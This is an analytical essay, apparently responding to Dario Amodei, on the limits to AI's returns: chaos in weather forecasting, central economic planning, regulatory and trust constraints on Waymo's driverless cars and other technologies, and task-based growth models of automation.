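A traditional forecast solves the equations of physics for air, heat and moisture on a global grid. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both AI and physics-based models, so it can compare them directly. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, its AI system has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than its physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. If errors double every two days, that extends the forecast by 4 to 11 hours. The gain is larger late in the forecast, when errors grow more slowly, and ECMWF puts it at up to a day for rain and snow. Physics-based forecasts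 have typically taken about a decade to gain a day.

Once trained, the AI models also produce forecasts 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as physics-based models, according to figures cited by Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*.

Some of the clearest gains are in forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can give an extra day of warning. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the model's track forecasts had been more accurate that year than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center.

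AI models do less well on the most violent weather. ECMWF's AI system tends to underestimate the strength of cyclones. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought as much as 446 millimetres of rain in a day to the southern Alps. ECMWF's AI and physics-based systems both predicted too little rain at the peaks, but ECMWF found that the AI system seemed to fall further short, probably in part because its grid cells are about 30 kilometres wide instead of 9. A newer model from Google DeepMind uses cells of roughly 11 kilometres for conditions at the surface. AI models also struggle to predict events more extreme than any in their training data, and a finer grid may not help with those.

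### Experiments that look for the limit

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an earlier AI model from Google DeepMind, to test how long a forecast could stay accurate if it started from the best possible conditions. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to adjust the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, beginning with a two-day forecast and lengthening it by three days at a time. Most runs stopped at 14 days, but 61 continued to 32 days.

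Adjusting the starting conditions reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the error in every case by at least 77 percent. In the longer runs, forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up remained useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the errors meteorologists normally make when estimating the current state of the atmosphere. On average, they strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests the standard dataset understates.

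However, the result is hard to interpret because the method requires data on the very weather it is meant to predict. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a small change to the starting conditions can grow roughly 16,000-fold in two weeks. An optimizer given the observed weather can use this sensitivity to steer the forecast towards it, compensating for GraphCast's own flaws as well as for errors in the starting conditions.

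Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. The error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. The test is a little unfair to their method, because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two starting snapshots and leaves out some variables. They conclude that part of the adjustment corrects the starting conditions and part makes up for errors in GraphCast itself. Adding the average adjustment to every set of starting conditions reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent, so nearly all of the benefit came from changes specific to one day's weather, which nobody yet knows how to find in advance.

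Another objection is that AI models understate how fast errors grow, so accurate initial conditions improve a forecast for longer in the model than they would in the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The paper compares four versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, tiny errors grew faster, much as they do in physics-based simulations, but the period of useful skill fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of that fall may be due to the number of steps, because the one-hour version needs 24 times as many as the 24-hour version and each step adds its own error.

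A cleaner test used a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at the shortest interval reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the same network trained only on those variables at longer intervals. An AI model can apparently learn the average effect of small processes without reproducing the errors they cause. This makes its forecasts better, but it also makes them a doubtful measure of how predictable the atmosphere is.

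The problem also affects some newer models designed to produce a realistic range of outcomes. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based system, using 50 forecasts from each for a single starting date in June 2021. The AI models matched the physics-based system's error growth at scales of 4,000 kilometres or more. But when one of them started with very small errors at a scale of about 400 kilometres, those errors should have grown rapidly and did not.

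Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, not with another run of the same model. They argue that if small errors scrambled large weather patterns within two weeks, no starting conditions should produce a good month-long forecast. This would be convincing if they had chosen the starting conditions without knowing the weather that followed. As it stands, the experiment gives some reason to doubt the two-week limit but doesn't establish a longer one.

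### Is the remaining gain marginal?

The table compares current forecast skill with estimates of how far ahead skill could extend. The studies measure skill in different ways, so the differences are approximate.

| Type of forecast or estimate | Days |
|---|---|
| Single forecast by the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather | 9 |
| Limit outside the tropics if starting errors were a tenth of today's | 15 |
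| Limit in pairs of detailed, nearly identical simulations | 17 (more than 20 in the tropics) |
| Skill of averages over many forecasts | up to 23 |
| GraphCast with starting conditions chosen in hindsight | 27.5 |

Even the lowest estimate of the limit is about six days beyond the current forecast range, so forecasts could extend roughly two-thirds further ahead. Amodei is right that enormous improvements in accuracy bring modest gains in time, but "marginally" understates the possible gain for weather, since six more days would matter a great deal to a city preparing for a flood.

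His example of the three-body problem fits his claim better than weather does. Physicists know the equations for three bodies exactly, so errors come only from measurement and rounding. Weather models also approximate clouds, rain and turbulence, and the formula for T leaves out the errors this causes. Intelligence can reduce those errors without any new measurements. ECMWF's AI system did so with much less computing power than the physics-based model, starting from the same estimates of the current weather.

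Reaching 15 days would probably also take much better starting data. Intelligence can only partly help with this because, as in particle physics, no analysis can recover what the instruments never recorded. Forecasters usually estimate the state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a recent forecast. *WeatherNext 3* describes a Google DeepMind model that also takes in the latest satellite data directly, so it can start a new forecast every hour. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports on an experimental system that skips the separate estimate. An AI could also decide where to send aircraft or balloons for the most informative readings.

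### Benefits that don't need a longer forecast

Chaos limits predictions of exactly what will happen, but the odds can often still be predicted. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that the statistics of a chaotic motion may be predictable even when its path isn't. Forecasters estimate the odds by running many slightly different forecasts, and AI has made this take much less computing power.

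ECMWF now runs an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026), the model's probabilities are as good as those of the physics-based system from week two to week six. It also predicts part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow-moving pattern of tropical storms, about eight days further ahead than the physics-based system does. On 29 November 2026 it forecast that Christmas week would be about 1°C warmer than normal across most of Europe. Such a forecast describes a shift in the odds and gives no useful information about the weather in one town on Christmas Day.

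A forecast can save money even if it only changes the odds of an event. Suppose frost would cost a fruit grower $100,000, protection costs $20,000 a week, and the chance of frost is 10 percent in an average week. Without a forecast, the grower does best to leave the crop unprotected and loses $10,000 a week on average. Now suppose a forecast puts the chance at 40 percent in one week out of five and 2.5 percent in the others. By protecting the crop only in the risky weeks, the grower reduces the average cost, including protection, to $6,000 a week.

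People can also make bad weather less harmful. Better drains reduce flood damage whether or not anyone predicted the rain, and a power grid with enough storage can cope with a week of little wind that nobody foresaw. An AI that designed cheaper drains or batteries would reduce the harm even if forecasts reached no further ahead.

When people can act on a system, frequent small corrections can replace long predictions. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable path under the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, a three-body problem. Its operators don't need to predict its position years ahead, because they measure its drift and correct its course about every three weeks.

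### The economy as a chaotic system

Amodei extends the idea of chaos to economics. He is "somewhat skeptical" that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, and thinks governments should not hand over economic policy to an AI even if it could solve the problem. The problem dates from 1920, when the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a planner without market prices could not tell whether steel was worth more in a bridge or a tractor. Friedrich Hayek later added that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, who often can't put it into words. For instance, a shopkeeper may know which customers would accept a substitute but never have written it down.

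In a footnote, Amodei suspects that the economy resembles a chaotic system and that people have to manage its complexity in a mostly decentralized way. The comparison explains why economic forecasts fail, but it is a poor argument against central planning. A planner who could measure the economy every hour and correct mistakes quickly would not need to predict it years ahead, just as the telescope's operators don't need long forecasts. Hayek's objection is that the planner can't get the measurements. Some of the information exists only once people have to choose between real alternatives at real prices, and people may have reasons to misreport the rest. Of the limits on Amodei's list, the need for data and constraints from humans fit this objection better than intrinsic complexity does.

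Unlike the atmosphere, the economy also reacts to predictions. If a trusted AI predicted that copper would double in price next month, traders would buy it immediately and drive up the price.

Amodei's footnote includes a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who told him that large companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to know enough centrally to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) develop the idea in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, arguing that AI can turn local, unwritten knowledge into data and can process far more information, and that both changes affect who should make decisions. If an AI learned the shopkeeper's habits from sales records and conversations, head office could make many of the shopkeeper's decisions. *AI and Economic Calculation*, an essay written after a Santa Fe Institute workshop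 on the subject, argues instead that machines can't do economic calculation for people.

Brynjolfsson's examples show that central control can work on a larger scale than Hayek might have expected, but not that it can replace markets. Walmart pays market prices for its goods and can lose dissatisfied customers to other stores, while a planner in charge of the whole economy would have neither check. AI would also make the planner's task harder if millions of households and companies used it to make more complicated decisions.

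Amodei's doubts are compatible with high returns to intelligence in economic policy. He notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, after their governments made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports, and left most other decisions to companies. He thinks AI advisers might do as well or better. They could do this without solving the calculation problem, but they would have to persuade governments to follow their advice.

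## Driverless cars: limits set by law, trust and habit

A driverless car needs the agreement of regulators and of the people who share the road with it, just as an AI that advises a finance minister needs the minister's agreement. Amodei calls such limits constraints from humans. Driverless cars are a good test of these constraints because the technology already works at scale, but its spread still depends on permission.

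### Waymo's record and who measured it

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offers driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It gives roughly half a million rides a week.

Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes in 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the gap is even wider for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo also claims a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes.

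All of those figures come from the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers (1.28 versus 4.06), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on crashes by human drivers. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact percentage, but the result would reverse only if the institute had overstated the human crash rate relative to Waymo's more than threefold.

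Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected if humans drove 271 million miles. With so few deaths expected, chance could hide even a large difference in risk. Waymo would need to drive well over a billion miles to show reliably that its cars halve the risk of death.

### Who gives permission, and what else takes time

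In California the state decides where driverless cars may go, and cities have no veto. In 2018 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo the state's first permit to test without a person behind the wheel. StateScoop reported that the permit covered 40 cars around Mountain View, and that Waymo said it would notify new communities and ask the DMV before expanding. In 2021 the DMV gave Waymo a deployment permit, which let it charge the public, but a commercial passenger service also needed authorization from the state's Public Utilities Commission (California DMV, 2021). The commission approved paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, over the objections of city officials and almost five years after the first driverless test permit.

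Arizona requires little more than a written statement that the cars comply with the law. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before the San Francisco approval. That gap is a rough upper estimate of the delay caused by California's rules, because part of it may be due to San Francisco's crowded, hilly streets, which are harder to drive.

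Waymo started public freeway rides around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in the same month, November 2025. If California's permits had been the obstacle, Phoenix, in Arizona, would probably have had freeway rides first. Waymo's cars had already been driving on California highways for years (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so most of the wait for public rides was for the company to become confident in its own technology.

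A company can also prepare its cars while it waits for permission. In late 2025 the DMV enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, but Waymo still needed the commission's approval for San Diego. CBS News quoted Waymo as planning to open there in mid-2026. A faster decision by the commission would have saved time only if the cars were ready before then.

Waymo needs time to prepare in each city, whatever the rules. It maps the area in detail, runs trials on closed courses and then tests on public roads in phases. It also needs enough cars. If each car gives 20 rides a day, half a million rides a week takes about 3,600 cars, and ten times as many rides would take about 32,000 more. Even with permission to operate nationwide, Waymo would have to wait for factories to build them.

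California's newer rules also apply to companies after they have a permit. Police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and the company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. These rules place some burden on Waymo, but they probably make it easier for a fire chief to accept driverless cars.

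### The freeway ban of November 2026

In May 2026, within months of Waymo starting its freeway service, several of its cars drove into sections of freeway closed for construction, and the company stopped its freeway rides. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. Freeway rides began to return in late July, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

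On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

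The DMV imposed the ban because the same failure had recurred after a recall and earlier corrective measures. The ban covers only the kind of road where the failure happened. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Its overall safety record doesn't resolve the DMV's concern, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous to a road crew.

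Shared software makes the danger worse. When a person misreads a row of traffic cones, other drivers may still get it right. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a mistake by one is likely to recur in others, as it did when three entered the same closure. (A good fix also reaches the whole fleet at once, which no driving school can match.)

Because of the ban, some passengers will now take the freeway with a human driver. If Waymo's safety advantage on freeways is as large as in its overall figures, the ban will cause some injuries. To weigh those injuries against the risk to construction workers, the DMV would need freeway crash rates for both Waymo and human drivers.

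The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. So Waymo mostly needs its cars to drive better. Most newly licensed drivers who had never seen a traffic break would work out that they should slow down when several patrol cars cross the lanes with their lights on. This is Patel's difficulty again, because a shortage of intelligence in the car looks from the outside like a constraint from humans.

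### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

Amodei names nuclear power and supersonic flight as working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. In both cases, regulation was only part of the problem.

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the sonic boom. The boom reaches a strip of ground about a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude, so an aircraft crossing 2,500 miles of country at 50,000 feet would be heard over about 125,000 square miles. At the average population density of the mainland United States, roughly 13 million people would hear each flight, while Concorde carried about 100 passengers.

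The ban did not apply over the oceans, but supersonic travel did not flourish there either. Concorde burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a jumbo jet that had about four times as many seats. It retired in 2003, and no airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to replace the ban with a noise standard. A few months earlier, the manufacturer Boom Supersonic had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground, but it does not expect its airliner to carry passengers until about the end of the decade.

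Nuclear power lost public support after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and building a reactor in the United States became slower and more expensive. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. A deadline like this would not have solved the main problem at the country's two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which received their licences in February 2012 but began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Their cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. Unfinished designs, badly made parts and the bankruptcy of the reactor supplier caused much of the delay.

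China finishes large reactors in about six years, so physics does not require eleven years. Chinese builders get regular practice, while American companies had started almost no reactors in three decades and had lost much of their skill. The effects of a human constraint can therefore continue after the constraint is removed. Neither order has had time to produce results, since a large reactor or a new airliner takes far longer than 18 months to build.

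### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such delays normal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

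In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan adds that slow adoption holds back innovation because AI now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving, where a company gets permission for a few cars, learns from what they encounter, and improves them enough to get permission for more. If a car meets a traffic break once in a million freeway miles, collecting 100 examples takes 100 million miles. Simulation could supply some of the examples, and a more intelligent system would need fewer, as human beginners already do. This feedback loop describes Waymo's history well, but it is less certain to apply to powerful AI.

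Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. They criticize technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They argue that AI is transformative and that human and organizational change will set the pace. They think analysis should start with finding a bottleneck and go on to ask how to ease it, for example how to speed up slow clinical trials.

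The essay by Kapoor and colleagues links to Amodei's forecast of a compressed century as an example of determinism. That is unfair, because Amodei lists human constraints among his five factors and discusses how to reform trials. He agrees with them that institutions matter and can change, and differs mainly on how fast. Kapoor and colleagues also cite resistance to self-driving cars as an obstacle to progress, since the cars are safer than human drivers. Their essay came out on 10 November, the day before California's ban took effect. The ban shows that people can have good reasons to oppose a technology even when its average record is good.

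Institutions can move quickly when the benefits are large and competitors are pressing, which is the best reply to the view that they move slowly. Covid vaccines reached the American public within a year. Amodei points out that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities. Waymo went from five cities in late 2025 to 15 metropolitan areas a year later. Places also compete, and once Phoenix had driverless taxis, other cities found it harder to argue that the taxis could not work.

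Still, fast growth from a small base can take a long time to matter. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and all of Waymo's driverless miles so far come to less than one ten-thousandth of that. If the average ride is five miles and the number of rides doubles every year, Waymo would need about eight years to reach 1 percent of American driving and almost 15 to reach all of it. Only the first falls within Amodei's window of five to ten years. A powerful AI might shorten the doubling time by designing cheaper cars and running the factories better, but each new city would still have to accept the cars.

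Ride-hailing is an even stronger example of rapid change. In 2012 Lyft and Sidecar began offering rides from ordinary drivers in San Francisco without the licences that California required. The Public Utilities Commission fined them that November and legalized the service the following September. Passengers liked it so much that the law changed within about a year, but the companies achieved this by operating before they had permission.

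### Constraints that people want

If an aligned AI would respect the law, as Amodei assumes, it could not use the ride-hailing companies' method, even if that method worked well. It would have to persuade people, offer them something better, or wait.

Cell division and the energy that computing requires limit progress regardless of what people want. A law can become stricter or looser in an afternoon, and many laws exist because people want what they protect. If an AI got the supersonic ban repealed and nothing else changed, more people would fly quickly and many more would hear sonic booms. An economist could count the hours saved as progress, but the 13 million people under each flight might disagree, because they gain nothing from someone else's faster trip.

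A rule can also be a clumsy way to protect something people want. The 1973 ban limits speed, but people on the ground object to noise, so it prohibits quiet supersonic aircraft as well as loud ones. A noise limit would protect the same people and let engineers try to design supersonic aircraft quiet enough to meet it. Intelligence has high returns here because it can find designs and rules that give both sides most of what they want without overruling either. Better detection of construction zones would likewise help both Waymo and road crews.

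Amodei observes that people usually adopt health and consumer technologies when they can choose for themselves, while the technologies that are truly held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Driverless cars involve both kinds of choice. People choose to ride in a Waymo half a million times a week, which suggests that trust and habit are weaker obstacles than they once seemed. But cyclists who share the road with these cars haven't made that choice, and only a public decision can take their interests into account.

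He also thinks it would be wrong to coerce people into accepting AI's benefits, and suspects that the pace he describes is close to what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. But he imagines AI helping "within ethical limits" to get around human constraints, for instance by creating new jurisdictions where clinical trials face less bureaucracy. A patient who travels there for a trial can agree to the risk, but road workers behind a row of cones have not agreed to share the closed lane with a robotaxi, even if the same cars prevent hundreds of injuries elsewhere.

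## The whole economy: growth models built on weak links

Even if Waymo drove every American mile, driving would be only one of thousands of tasks that people do. Growth economists study what happens to total output as machines take over these tasks one by one while people keep doing some of them. In their recent models, the tasks are weak links, meaning that each is essential and low output in any one limits total output.

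### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces many times as much. Musicians' wages had still risen, because musicians would otherwise have left for better-paid work. Concerts, like teaching and nursing, therefore became increasingly expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

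The disease also slows growth. Suppose an economy spends half its money on goods and half on care, and people want the two in fixed proportions. Factories become 5 percent more productive each year, while each carer still looks after the same number of patients. At first, the whole economy's productivity grows 2.5 percent a year, half the rate in factories. After 47 years, factories are ten times as productive, but goods take only 9 percent of spending, so growth has fallen below 0.5 percent a year. In slides on AI and growth, Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, summarizes Baumol's point as growth being held back by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

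Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. They treat AI as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation. In their model, production consists of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one, and machines keep taking over tasks from people. As automated tasks become cheap, spending shifts to the tasks that improve slowly, and these increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. This may explain why American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year for 150 years despite electricity, engines and computers. Each new technology sped up some tasks, but those tasks then made up a smaller share of the economy.

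Their model still allows explosive growth if AI automates every task in both production and research. When machines do all the work of making goods, output grows exponentially without any more workers, as it does in Kording and Marinescu's model once robots can replace human physical labour. When machines also do the research, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and in the equations income becomes infinite in finite time, though in reality a shortage of energy or land would stop it first. If people still have to do even one essential task, the output of that task limits total output.

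### How a task passes from people to machines

In the 2017 model a machine's productivity at a given task never changed, and the pace of automation was simply an assumption. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, let machines and people improve at different rates in each task, and let firms choose between them. Version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, sets σ between tasks at 0.3. Within a task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

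Yᵢ = ψₖ · Kᵢ + ψₗ · Lᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and workers assigned to it, and ψₖ and ψₗ (psi) are their productivities. If a machine costs r a year and a worker costs w, a firm automates the task once a machine can do it at least as cheaply as a worker, which happens when ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w.

At that moment the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving. If machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people, then 20 years after the switch the machine does the task for about half what workers would cost at the original wages and prices.

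### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

Suppose AI makes one group of tasks infinitely productive and changes nothing else. To find the gain, divide all tasks into that group (F, for fast) and the rest (R), and let s be the fast group's share of GDP beforehand. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before, output is

Y^ρ = a · F^ρ + b · R^ρ

where a and b are weights. In a competitive economy each group's share of spending equals its share of this sum, so b · R^ρ = (1 − s) · Y^ρ. Because ρ is negative, F^ρ shrinks to zero as F grows without limit, which leaves

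Y_new^ρ = (1 − s) · Y^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the gain:

Y_new / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the same ceiling as in Kording and Marinescu's two-sector model when physical output is fixed. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a task that takes no time. The table shows output as a multiple of its original level.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
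|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work (one third of GDP) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to represent AI that does all cognitive work. Unlimited cognitive work of every kind raises output by only about a fifth when σ is 0.3, the value they use, but more than triples it when σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends almost entirely on σ, which nobody has measured for a change this large.

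The formula also leaves displaced workers idle. If half of all workers lose cognitive jobs to AI and can do the remaining work as well as those already doing it, the labour available for that work doubles. With the number of machines fixed and σ at 0.3, output then rises by 48 percent instead of 19 percent. With σ at 0.5, it rises by 100 percent instead of 50 percent. Retraining accountants as electricians takes years, so the smaller figures better describe the first effects, and the larger ones describe what might follow.

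### Seventy years of American automation

To learn how automation has affected growth so far, Jones and Tonetti split up the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra machines and extra labour do not explain. Their key equation is

productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income) × (machines' lead over people)

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with everything else, such as better-quality goods. Machines' lead is how much faster they improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Productivity in the American private business sector grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1 percent and a lead of at least 3.6 percentage points. Weighted by machines' average 35 percent share of income, that lead accounts for roughly all of the growth.

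The figure for people is low partly because official statistics exclude the effect of longer schooling. In a comparison Jones and Tonetti suggest, a graduate today would probably not be much better than a graduate of 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix (a standard calculation in algebra) without a computer.

They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while the existing machines kept improving at the same rate. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth would have disappeared. The machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvement would then have added almost nothing.

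The 1950 calculation bears on Amodei's question of how much being smarter helps. In this model, returns fall quickly as a machine gets better at what it already does, but growth continues if the machine becomes able to do something new. A chess program a thousand times stronger than today's would be worth little, but a robot that could do an electrician's job even slightly more cheaply than a person would start a long series of gains.

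The weakest part of the accounting is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate were half as high, the minimum estimate of machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving little support for the claim that machines drove growth.

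The calculation also depends on firms automating tasks with above-average labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti support this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Tasks that people do slowly are expensive because they take many hours of labour, and machines often excel at them.

### Two speeds of improvement

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks, and output rises further. Jones and Tonetti run the model from about 2020 with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines keep the 3.6-point lead of the private business sector. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the lead has been 9.5 points.

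In the first calibration, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 percent. In the second, growth starts at 4.2 percent and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider even that explosion slow, because the loop takes about 40 years to remove the last important weak links.

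They also vary how much work stays with people in the end.

| Tasks that stay with people | Machines' eventual share of income | Eventual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, permanently | 0 | 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | about 37 percent | depends on the strength of the loop |
| None after some date | 100 percent | explosive |

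In the top row, machines end up doing 97 percent of the tasks but earn almost nothing because their output is so cheap. People doing the last 3 percent receive nearly all income. This is bad for growth but good for wages. In the first calibration, these three futures look the same for about 75 years. Whether people keep some tasks forever therefore hardly matters for Amodei's five to ten years, and evidence from those years would hardly help settle the question.

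When the human share shrinks towards zero, the long-run result depends on Φ (phi), which measures how strongly the loop feeds on itself:

Φ = [λ/(1 − φ)] · [θₗ + θₖ · S/(1 − S)]

In the first bracket, which describes research, λ measures how strongly new ideas respond to research spending, and φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for more. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, because ideas have been getting harder to find, so the bracket equals one third. In the second bracket, θₗ and θₖ (theta) are the percentages by which people and machines become more productive when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and S is machines' long-run share of income. As with Cunningham's condition for AI research, the threshold is one. Growth settles at a steady rate below it and explodes above it.

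Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 in their first, cautious calibration and at 2.06 in their second. With the population growing 1 percent a year, even a Φ of 0.95 leads to long-run growth of 0.95/0.05, or 19 percent a year, though the economy approaches that rate very slowly.

The value is also so close to the threshold that a small change in its inputs could push it across. It is based on a long-run machine share of 0.36. Version 0.4 gives the formula for this share as 1/(μ(1 − σ)), where μ describes how much worse machines are at the hardest tasks. With the stated values of 3.46 for μ and 0.3 for σ, the formula yields 0.41 instead. Φ is then about 1.13, and growth eventually explodes in both calibrations. The formula gives 0.36 only if σ is 0.2.

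### A lower elasticity in later versions

Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change. In their main simulation, income by 2060 was 19 percent above trend in version 0.3, from January 2026, 13 percent in March, and 15 percent in slides that Charles Jones presented in May. In the slides' fast case, now called "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

Later versions appear to use a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports a calculation from Charles Jones's article in the journal's summer 2026 issue. In that calculation, AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives 19 percent when σ is 0.2 and 35 percent when it is 0.3.

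The latest version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), came out on 23 November as National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 36050. A day later, Neely's *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (2026) reported two of its results. Output rises by less than 1 percent if tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times as productive, but it immediately falls by 68 percent if the same tasks become a tenth as productive.

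Both results follow from the same CES formula. When tasks with a share s become m times as productive and nobody changes jobs,

Y_new / Y = [(1 − s) + s · m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When s is 0.01 and σ is 0.2, a tenfold improvement raises output by 0.25 percent, while a tenfold deterioration lowers it by 68 percent. The loss is 39 percent when σ is 0.3 and 8 percent when σ is 0.5.

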